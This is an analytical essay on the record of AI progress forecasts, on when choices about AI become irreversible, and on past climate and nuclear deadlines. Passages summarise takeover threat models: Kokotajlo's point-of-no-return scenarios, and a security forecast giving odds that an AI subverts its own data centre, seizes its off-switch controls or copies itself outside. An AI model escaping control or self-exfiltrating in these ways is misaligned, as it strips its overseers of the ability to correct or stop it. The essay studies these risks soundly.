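LEAP's experts had been more optimistic, though they disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the chance is the same in each of the fifteen years, 81% works out to about 10% a year and 30% to about 2%. So even an expert who said 81% would probably have been surprised if it had happened by the following autumn.

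Todd had given the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had suspected that solving hard problems with known answers was quite different from having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". This doesn't fit the usual story of overexcited executives and sober experts, but it is only one case, and Schmidt may have been wrong about other things.

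The other ESPAI milestones will take longer to judge. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave several nearer milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, so a fair count has to wait until then.

### Authors who grade themselves

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put many numbers in *AI 2027*, partly so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. By October, Todd was citing a range of 70–90% from the group's later work.

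Pace here means the time it took to reach some value in the *AI 2027* scenario, divided by the time it took in the real world. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, companies reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, about six months later, so the pace for valuation was roughly a third. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, so the pace for revenue was a little above 1.

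The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the second method was worse, and it does let a category with many predictions dominate the result. But someone who preferred it could have reported in February 2026 that the world was moving at 84% of the scenario's pace.

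A small change in the pace of progress shifts the dates calculated from it. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for that moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

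The grades also depend on judgements that an outsider might have made differently. METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph they published, which contained an error. Comparing growth with the model run is a fairer test of what the group believed, while comparing it with the published curve is a fairer test of what they told readers. Nobody had directly measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so they compared the scenario with their own later estimates. One prediction was that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace messaging programs Slack and Teams. The group didn't think many people used agents that way, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because the agents were working more independently.

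Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for admitting the graphing error, publishing a spreadsheet of their grades and reaching a verdict that didn't flatter them. A grader with no stake in the scenario would still be more convincing, especially on the predictions that have no numbers. Slower progress than in the scenario doesn't make the authors' forecasts wrong, because their own median dates were later than the scenario's. Revenue, however, has outpaced the scenario. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by then Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

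Benaich's team, whose annual predictions include "AGI 2027", also grades its own work. The State of AI Report now has 69 graded forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. For the latest ten forecasts, those rates are lower, at 20% and 45%. The team gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is a good result, which depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

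### Scorecards of bold claims

Forecasters do much worse on public scorecards of famous claims. The AI Forecast Ledger listed eleven forecasts on 4 September 2026. Five had a verdict, of which one was a hit and four were misses. The misses were Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code (though it was unclear whose code he meant), Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

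The one hit was the gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A bet at good odds can be worth taking even if the event is unlikely, so we can't tell from the entry how likely Yudkowsky thought it was.

Five verdicts are too few to establish a success rate. If 60% of such claims came true, a sample of five would still contain one hit or none about 9% of the time. The AI Forecast Ledger also aims to record "the loudest public predictions", so its sample can't represent AI forecasts in general. Its list changed from twelve forecasts, seven of them open, in the 15 August issue to eleven, six of them open, by September.

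The choice of test can matter as much as the selection of forecasts. Hinton's claim was about AI's ability, but the Ledger judged it by whether AI had reduced the demand for radiologists or their number. The verdict would probably have been the same under a test of ability, since his forecast would have failed that in 2021 too.

Musk's forecasts have been clearer, and they were too early. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his April 2024 guess that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but in 28 months the date had moved two years later. People shouldn't treat his latest date as fresh evidence, although the shift alone doesn't prove he was insincere, just as it doesn't for the forecaster whose milestone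 is always four years away.

Other lists can mislead readers who don't check how they work. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) gives an average score of 17.9 out of 100 to eighteen predictions from a 2024 essay by Amodei, on subjects such as curing disease and reducing poverty. The score is the site's own judgement of how far the world has moved towards each outcome, so a low score doesn't show that a prediction was wrong. Amodei's medical predictions, for instance, were for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they can't have failed yet. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", and has no category for predictions that came true.

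Some collections do include forecasts that underestimated AI. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor revisits her 2023 guess that AI would probably still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy, similar to an example she gave. She marks it false and says she underestimated language models, especially the effect of reasoning models. Few people outside the field would have noticed this error, because the prediction was modest and never made the news.

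### Why panels can be too slow and famous people too fast

A panel's median and a scorecard of bold forecasts could err in opposite directions even if they drew on the same people. Suppose 100 people give median dates for a milestone that arrives in 2027. Ten say 2025, 45 say 2030 and 45 say 2040. The median of all 100 is 2030, which is three years too late. A scorecard of the ten boldest forecasts shows ten misses, all two years too early. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts underestimated AI, based on the panel, or that AI predictions keep failing, based on the scorecard.

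The records also cover different questions. Panels have mostly forecast test scores, revenue and time horizons. Organisers like these questions because someone publishes the answer within a year or two, and companies work hard to raise many of these numbers. The famous failed forecasts mostly concern jobs, the spread of AI through businesses, or intelligence in general, where a high test score may have little effect for years. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI becomes impressive at the pace expected by people with short timelines, but useful at the slower pace expected by people with long ones. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than even the enthusiastic volunteers predicted, and customers presumably pay for something they find useful.

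Each sample leaves out people whose forecasts might have changed the results. ESPAI surveys researchers who publish at conferences, and they may know less about unreleased models than employees of the leading companies do. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change is often sensible. Company leaders see the new models first, but they have products to sell and investors to impress. Scorecards also leave out the leaders who say nothing about dates.

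Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. Readers can use it to learn something from the leaders' claims without fully believing them. But the rule is based on claims about the near future and on eighteen months in which AI improved unusually fast. The leaders' five-year forecasts have no similar record, so multiplying one of those by three would be a guess.

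## Working out when a choice stops being reversible

Even someone who knew exactly when an AI milestone would arrive wouldn't know how long people had left to change its effects, because that also depends on what they could do, how long it would take and what it would cost. Test scores and trend lines are little help in estimating any of this. Some of the best evidence comes from older technologies, such as railways and typewriters, where people later found early choices hard to undo.

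### Degrees of irreversibility

Some outcomes are impossible to undo, and human extinction is the clearest example. More often, people could undo an outcome but find it too expensive. Spain's railways use a different gauge (the width between the rails) from those of France, so trains can't simply run through. Converting the Spanish network would cost an estimated $5 billion or so, which has ruled it out, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain economies. But the mismatch has become more expensive as Spain's trade with the rest of Europe has grown, so conversion may eventually be worth the money. India and Australia had mixed gauges for a century before they made much progress towards a common one.

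Other outcomes can be reversed, but only by some people. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons that belonged mostly to the mines. The law required the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate the owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. By one estimate that Puffert cites, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%, yet no railway could make the change pay. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared. The government could therefore have reversed the choice in 1930, even though a railway manager could not.

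People who claim that a window for acting on AI will close rarely specify what they mean by "close". "After 2030 it will be too late to regulate AI" could mean that regulation will be impossible, that it will cost more than voters will accept, or that a small country will no longer be able to do it alone. Evidence that a small country won't be able to regulate AI alone wouldn't support the claim that regulation will be impossible.

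### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people whose careers depend on when AI might take over often plan around the wrong date. The date that matters to them is the point of no return, when they can no longer reduce the risk significantly. He thought this could come years before AI controlled any government, and even before anyone deployed superhuman AGI.

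He gave three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AI might need years to conquer the world, but people could oppose it only with another unaligned AI. In the second, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown, while AI's abilities improve much faster than methods for keeping it safe. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously.

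These examples show how a window could close early, but not that it will. The second and third are also less clearly irreversible than the first, because political opposition can fade. A serious accident might change voters' minds in a month, but it wouldn't help solve the technical problem in the first example.

One reader objected that the post treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. Suppose only a net can stop a falling ball, and the net breaks if the ball is moving too fast. The last moment to stop the ball depends on the strength of the net, so it makes no sense to work out that moment first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. A historian could record the definite day of an AI takeover, but the point of no return has no such date because it depends on who is trying to prevent the takeover and what they are able to do.

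Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return for a particular "we", a group with some influence to lose, and that he measured the loss against the influence the group has now. His post had also allowed that the loss of control might take several years or might already have begun. This answers much of the objection but leaves "significantly" undefined. If a group's influence shrinks by a quarter each year, it falls to half its present level in about two and a half years and to a tenth in eight. Someone could reasonably put the point of no return at either date.

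Influence can also grow. Another reader pointed out that people will understand the problem better over time, so they may be able to do more about it later, even with less time left. Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds despite these objections. A career plan that takes ten years to produce results can fail because the useful work had to happen in year six, even if nothing dramatic happens until year fifteen. But a date for the point of no return means little unless the forecaster names the group and the remedy it applies to.

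### Costs that climb and costs that jump

If an outcome gradually becomes harder to reverse, waiting another year adds to the difficulty, but missing the deadline by a month hardly matters. Being a month late could be as bad as never acting if the difficulty jumps at the deadline. A claim that a choice becomes irreversible in a given year therefore needs a reason to expect a jump, or at least a very steep rise, in difficulty around that year.

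*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models one way a choice can gradually become hard to reverse, in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one version of the model, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. B would be better for everyone once enough people used it, but they all choose A because each newcomer takes whichever is worth more at the time.

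Suppose a government decides to switch the market to B by paying each newcomer just enough to choose it, until B can attract people without help. The table shows the total it would have to pay, in the model's units, if existing users of A keep it.

| People already using A | Total subsidy needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 50 | 207 |
| 100 | 435 |
| 200 | 1,140 |

The market moves toward A from the first sale, but the cost of redirecting it rises smoothly. A government with 300 to spend could still act when A has 50 users but not when A has 100. A government with 1,000 could wait longer, so the two have different points of no return in the same market.

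Critics doubt that markets often get stuck this way. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that if people can foresee that B will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replied that people often can't foresee this, especially when a product is new. This matters for AI because a company or government that foresees a bad outcome may pay to avoid it, and a simple extrapolation leaves that out.

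The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its success to a few years in the late nineteenth century. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts were on sale. Then typists began to learn touch typing, which instructors taught on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. By the mid-1890s, in David's account, the market had locked in to QWERTY. Retraining typists was getting more expensive while changing the keyboards was getting cheaper, so manufacturers of other layouts switched to QWERTY.

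Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from Dvorak covered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis thought the experiments behind such claims were unreliable, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2–6%. Puffert cites a later estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still list QWERTY's inferiority among the misconceptions that David's article spread.

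If another layout is only a few per cent better, most people keep QWERTY because changing isn't worth the trouble. In that case, its survival for more than a century is little evidence of whether they could change if they had a strong reason to. Similarly, an AI company or technical standard may dominate for years, but that doesn't show that nobody could displace it.

A choice can also become harder to reverse because people learn about a technology's harms too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in 1980. Early on, society can easily change a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people who cite the dilemma often ignore the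 rest of his work, which was largely about keeping mistakes easy to correct. Collingridge found that the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, which he called its "control cost", was high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

The dilemma has turned out to be less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags behind a new technology but often catches up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers cut emissions. In such cases, acting became politically easier over time, because growing harm made the case for rules easier to win and better engineering made the rules cheaper to meet. The article adds that catching up works only if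 nature doesn't suffer a sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

It also describes cases where people acted early despite knowing very little. In the 1970s, biologists paused the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while they assessed the risks. They could do this partly because they were a small, close-knit group that relied on public funding. AI only partly fits this pattern. A few companies train the most capable models in large data centres, which makes those companies easier to find and regulate. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because the name covers so many different things.

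Releasing a model's weights comes closest to a true jump from reversible to irreversible. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on openly released models, warns that developers can't recall such models and that users can remove the built-in safeguards with further training. A developer can easily cancel a release the day before, but a few days afterward thousands of people may have copies, and the developer can't get them all back however much it spends.

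Releasing a model's weights is one of the few points of no return with a known date, and sometimes a known hour. But only the release of that model is irreversible. The developer can still withhold the next one, and governments can still protect whatever people might use the released model to attack. If a rival is about to publish the weights of a similar model, withholding one may only delay the same result by a few months. A claim that a window is closing for open models in general therefore needs to identify which ability would be dangerous to release and the year in which someone is likely to release it.

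The most extreme form of lock-in would be an institution that AI keeps running indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 essay that AGI would make such institutions technically feasible. Human institutions drift because leaders die and successors disagree about what the founders wanted. An institution run by AI could store its goals in detail, without errors, and use copies of the same AI systems to carry them out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

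In that case reversal would get harder during the negotiations and then suddenly much harder. Any major power could refuse to join at first, but once the institution could defeat every opponent, it would end only if its own goals required that. The essay covers what would be possible and gives no year. In an earlier Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blogger who had argued that this century could shape the very distant future admitted that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The essay is far more thorough, but nobody has built such an institution, so there is no record to use in estimating how long one would last.

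### From an arrival date to a closing date

When a remedy works only if it is in place before the milestone arrives, the last date to start work on it is easy to calculate:

closing date = arrival date − time the remedy takes

Nobody knows the arrival date, so the closing date is uncertain too. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 75% by the end of 2038. If the remedy takes two years, there is a 25% chance that the window closes by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2036. The table gives closing dates for other remedies, calculated the same way. The last two columns assume that the probability of arrival rises steadily from zero at the end of 2026 to 25% at the end of 2028, and then between the forecaster's other dates.

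| Time the remedy takes | Closing dates (25%, 50%, 75%) | Chance of finishing in time, starting at the end of 2026 | Starting a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2027, 2030, 2037 | 88% | 75% |
| 2 years | 2026, 2029, 2036 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 years | 2023, 2026, 2033 | 50% | 46% |
| 10 years | 2018, 2021, 2028 | 32% | 29% |

The median closing date for the ten-year remedy was 2021, five years ago, but work that begins now still has about a one in three chance of finishing in time. If someone announced that the window had closed, many people would wrongly conclude that there was no point in starting. The two-year remedy also has no sharp cutoff at the end of 2029. Each year of delay lowers the chance of success by some amount, and a planner needs to weigh that loss against the drawbacks of acting now.

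The time a remedy takes is also uncertain, and often less studied than the arrival date. Governments may take ten years over a treaty in calm times and one year in a crisis. If a forecaster is unsure whether a remedy needs two years or five, her median closing date could be 2029 or 2026, a difference as large as those in many disputes about AI progress. If the remedy still works after the milestone arrives, she should subtract the lead time from the date the outcome becomes fixed, which may be years after the arrival date.

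To judge how likely the window is to close at all, she has to estimate three things: whether the milestone arrives by a given date, whether it then locks the outcome in, and whether nobody can correct the outcome afterwards without unacceptable losses. Each estimate should assume that the earlier steps have happened. The table shows three invented forecasters who agree completely about when the milestone will arrive.

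| Forecaster | Milestone arrives by the end of 2031 | It locks the outcome in | No later correction is possible | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| In between | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Relaxed | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

The highest result is 36 times the lowest, and better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't narrow that gap. To resolve it, the forecasters would have to discuss what could be undone and by whom. Critics of longer chains have pointed out that estimates that multiply several steps can be too low, and this one leaves out other ways for the window to close. In Kokotajlo's example about persuasion, people lose their influence before any powerful AI exists. If the forecaster in the middle row gave such routes a 5% chance of closing the window in cases where the milestone doesn't close it, her total would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

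### The clock set to 9 October 2027

The campaign website DitchAI displays a countdown to 9 October 2027, the date it gives for AI systems to "surpass the point of recoverable human oversight". The site explains the calculation. The date comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a computer security supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario.

Dean measures an AI's hacking skill by its "hacking horizon". An AI with a 400-hour horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals 400 hours. In the scenario, the leading American company's best AI has a horizon of 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December. Dean estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about 3,000 hours to take over some of the computers it runs on, and that it would reach this level "around October 2027".

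DitchAI narrowed that month to a specific day by assuming a constant rate of exponential growth between the two figures. Growing from 400 hours to 3,000 is a 7.5-fold increase, while growing from 400 to 200,000 is a 500-fold increase. The logarithm of 7.5 is about 32% of the logarithm of 500, so the AI reaches 3,000 hours 32% of the way through the four months, or after about 39.5 days. Counting from the end of August, that is 9 October.

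But Dean's table gives only months. If both figures refer to the start of the month, the same calculation gives 9 September. Other choices also change the date.

| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 9 October 2027 |
| Both figures refer to the start of the month | 9 September 2027 |
| The growth curve also fits Dean's figure of 24 hours for April | About 17 October 2027 |
| The AI needs ten times the hacking horizon | Late November 2027 |
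| Progress has been 75% as fast as in the scenario since April 2025 | August 2028 |
| Events from January 2027 on happen five times faster | Late February 2027 |
| Events from January 2027 on happen five times slower | November 2030 |

The date depends much less on the 3,000-hour threshold than on the scenario's assumption that the horizon grows 500-fold in four months. The threshold came from a workshop poll of about ten people, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. But at the scenario's growth rate that autumn, multiplying it by ten delays the date by only about six weeks. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, as some forecasters expect of METR's time horizon, the same tenfold increase would take more than a year.

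DitchAI's clock counts down to a single day, although the site acknowledges that the events of 2027 could happen about five times faster or slower than in the scenario, and gives a range from February 2027 to late 2030. The site also calls the clock's date the median estimate, but 2027 was the scenario authors' most likely year, not their median.

A more serious problem is that the event in the calculation isn't a point of no return. Dean calls it partial subversion, which means that the AI runs programs nobody is monitoring, and people either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the computers down completely. Shutting down a data centre would be expensive, but the definition assumes that it would restore control. An AI that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

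Dean's own probabilities are estimates of the chance that an attempt by the leading company's best AI would succeed. They rise over several months and don't jump in October.

| What the AI attempts | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Take over some of the computers it runs on | 30% | 80% |
| Take over the whole cluster, including the controls for switching it off | 10% | 50% |
| Copy itself outside the data centre | 4% | 30% |

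A straight line between the figures in the last row gives about a 12% chance that an AI trying to copy itself out on 9 October would succeed. The chance that an AI escapes is lower, because it might not try. An escape would close the window only if people couldn't find and stop the copies.

The site also says the point of no return depends on AI acting without approval, people's failure to understand it, and the lack of any international agreement that could pause its training. But the calculation includes only hacking ability, so the clock would still show 9 October if governments signed such an agreement next month.

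## Earlier warnings that time was running out

Long before anyone set deadlines for AI, scientists and politicians warned that people had only a few years left to prevent a climate catastrophe or a nuclear war. Many of those deadlines have passed without disaster. Some of the warnings were wrong, but others may have led people to act in time to prevent the disaster. In at least one case, governments did run out of time to meet a goal they had set.

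### Seventy-nine climate warnings

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, the oldest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 made later put it 21 years ahead. Many predictions of human-level AI have also put it about 20 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

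About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than others, and the predictions that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. But politicians and celebrities get attention whatever they say, and they may also hedge less, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, someone who learns about climate warnings online will mostly find the confident ones.

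Even if all 48 clearly failed, they wouldn't show that the risk was negligible. If each had an independent 5% chance of coming true, there would be about an 8.5% chance of all 48 failing. The record is strong evidence against anyone who claimed to be certain, but much weaker evidence against someone who put the risk at 5%.

Some warnings gave a date after which it would be too late to act, rather than a date for the disaster itself, so they weren't clearly wrong when the date passed without one. In March 2009 the then Prince Charles said that people had less than 100 months to change their behaviour before they risked catastrophic climate change. When Carnegie Mellon University announced Rode and Fischbeck's study, it listed him among forecasters who had failed repeatedly. The 100 months ran out in July 2017, but nothing that happened that month could have shown whether he was right, because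 the catastrophe he had in mind might follow decades later.

A claim that a goal will be out of reach after a given year is wrong if people miss the deadline and still reach the goal. Confirming such a claim takes longer and usually depends on calculations about what is still achievable. In a 2017 Nature essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising beyond 2020 or even stayed level, according to Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). The agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

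Apart from a dip during the pandemic, emissions did not fall. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the opportunity to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot had "been lost", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The essay was therefore right, or nearly right, about the 1.5°C goal. It was too pessimistic about the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, which UNEP thinks governments can still meet. Someone who had marked the warning as failed on 1 January 2021, because nothing had happened, would have been wrong about the 1.5°C goal.

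### From a range of dates to "twelve years"

The best-known climate deadline began as a range. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The Guardian's headline that day was *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). The article's more careful opening sentence said that the world had a dozen years to keep warming to 1.5°C, and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen the risks of drought, floods and extreme heat.

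*Communications*, Pearce and Lindemer's study of how the IPCC presents its work, describes how activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion took up the twelve-year figure, as did the World Economic Forum and UNEP. By March 2019 the president of the UN General Assembly was telling governments that they had eleven years left to avert catastrophe, according to UN Climate Change's *General Assembly High-Level Meeting Urges Climate Ambition* (2019). The IPCC never issued an official clarification.

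Sources disagree about where the 12-year figure came from. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the early end of the IPCC's range, which ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The progressive news site ThinkProgress replied that it came from the emissions cuts needed by 2030, in an article that The National Interest republished as *We Don't Have 12 Years to Save the Climate* (2019).

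Myles Allen, the lead author responsible for that part of the IPCC report, objected to both readings in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He put warming at just over 1°C and rising by a little more than 0.2°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2040. It would reach 1.5°C in twelve years if it was already 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C a decade, which was within the range of uncertainty. But he saw no reason to think that the climate would collapse at 1.5°C.

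| What people took "twelve years" to mean | Basis in the IPCC report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming reaches 1.5°C in 2030 | The early end of the range | Close to current projections |
| Emissions have to fall by about half by 2030 | Scenarios with a 50–67% chance of staying below 1.5°C | Governments' new pledges would cut them by 5–8% from 2025 levels |
| Catastrophe strikes, or becomes inevitable, in 2030 | None | No boundary at that date |

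The slogan in the first row has held up surprisingly well. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years, roughly a decade before Allen's best estimate. But Allen objected mainly to what people said would happen then. He expected most of the teenagers on climate strike to find that 2030 did not feel like Armageddon, and wondered what they would think of the warning.

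Twelve years was too long an estimate for the goal of avoiding any significant overshoot. UNEP declared that goal lost after eight years, several years before warming was expected to cross the limit, because governments can't cut emissions to zero immediately.

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, still describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. On that path, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. As in 2018, a headline went further than the scientists did, with UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a UN information page, declaring the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable".

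### The argument over climate deadlines

Asayama and colleagues explain how climate campaigners arrived at a countdown. Governments first chose a temperature limit. Scientists then calculated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit before reaching it, and divided that amount by the current rate of emissions to get the time left. Research institutes in Canada and Germany put the result on public clocks. Unlike DitchAI's clock, these clocks would slow down if governments cut emissions, and removing carbon dioxide from the air could turn them back.

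The paper raised the concern that politicians facing such a deadline would look for ways to extend it. One way was to count the budget up to when the temperature returns to 1.5°C, so that a temporary overshoot no longer counts as failure. UNEP adopted a benchmark of this kind in 2026, which reduced the gap between conditional pledges and the required emissions in 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion without any new pledges. UNEP explained the change openly and had good reason for it, since nobody can now follow its old scenario, which required emissions cuts starting in 2020.

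Their other example was solar geoengineering, or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. This could hold the temperature down without reducing emissions, so the world would have to remove the extra carbon later or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely. They also worried that governments might use a declared emergency to justify authoritarian measures, and that people would stop trusting climate science if an expected disaster didn't arrive.

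ThinkProgress answered that campaigners who cited 2030 were warning that without deep emissions cuts by then, nobody could prevent catastrophic warming in the decades that followed, and that they hadn't predicted a disaster in 2030 itself. The article argued that deadlines were justified because much of the damage would last for centuries. The climatologist Michael Mann told the site that having no targets or timelines would give "a free pass to polluters".

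This reply answers the charge of false prophecy better than it addresses the loss of trust. Many people heard a prediction of disaster, whatever the campaigners meant, and will judge it by what they see in 2030. The article also set its own deadline, claiming that if Donald Trump won the US election in November 2020, there would be no prospect of making the necessary cuts by 2030. Trump lost, so nobody can test that claim, but the cuts still did not follow.

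No one knows how much the deadline achieved. School strikes and declarations of a climate emergency multiplied after the 2018 report, and even Asayama and colleagues accept that the countdown may have increased the sense of urgency. But the strikes might have grown without it. Allen suggested another way to convey urgency, by putting a price on delay. Each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that someone will have to remove later, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne. Because the bill grows every year, people have a reason to act now and would have an equally good one in 2031.

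### Bombs that did not go off

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a talk to a meeting of American scientists on 27 December 1960, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said they faced a choice between a risk and a certainty. The risk was an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, starting with a ban on tests. Without an agreement, he said, it was certain that the arms race would speed up, that China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years, and that within ten years, at most, "some of those bombs are going off".

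People who quote this as a failed prophecy tend to leave out the condition. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. If that counts as the agreement Snow wanted, the condition failed and his prediction can't be scored. If it doesn't, because testing continued underground and the superpowers kept building weapons, he was wrong. No nuclear explosion occurred by accident or in war before the end of 1970. (In 1966 the conventional explosives in two hydrogen bombs detonated when an American bomber crashed in Spain, but even a generous judge would hardly accept that.)

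Snow based his certainty on the odds. If enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". Any event whose yearly risk stays above some minimum becomes almost certain over a long enough period, but that doesn't give a date. A 1% risk each year amounts to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. To be even 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have had to assume a yearly risk of about 26%, and he gave no reason for a figure that high.

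His claim about how easily countries could make plutonium was better supported. He thought a dozen or more states could equip themselves in about six years. Many had the ability but chose not to use it. The same difference between what is possible and what people do causes errors in AI forecasts.

President John F. Kennedy was more careful. At a press conference in March 1963, he said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975, six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons too. There are nine nuclear powers today.

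Kennedy used the fear that nuclear weapons would spread to argue for the test ban, which he got five months later, and most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1968. His warning may have helped prevent the spread he feared. But many governments had other reasons not to build the bomb, such as its cost and the protection of an ally. Nobody can say with confidence how many nuclear powers there would have been without the treaties, so the low number of nuclear powers doesn't show whether Kennedy exaggerated.

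### The failure of the Baruch Plan

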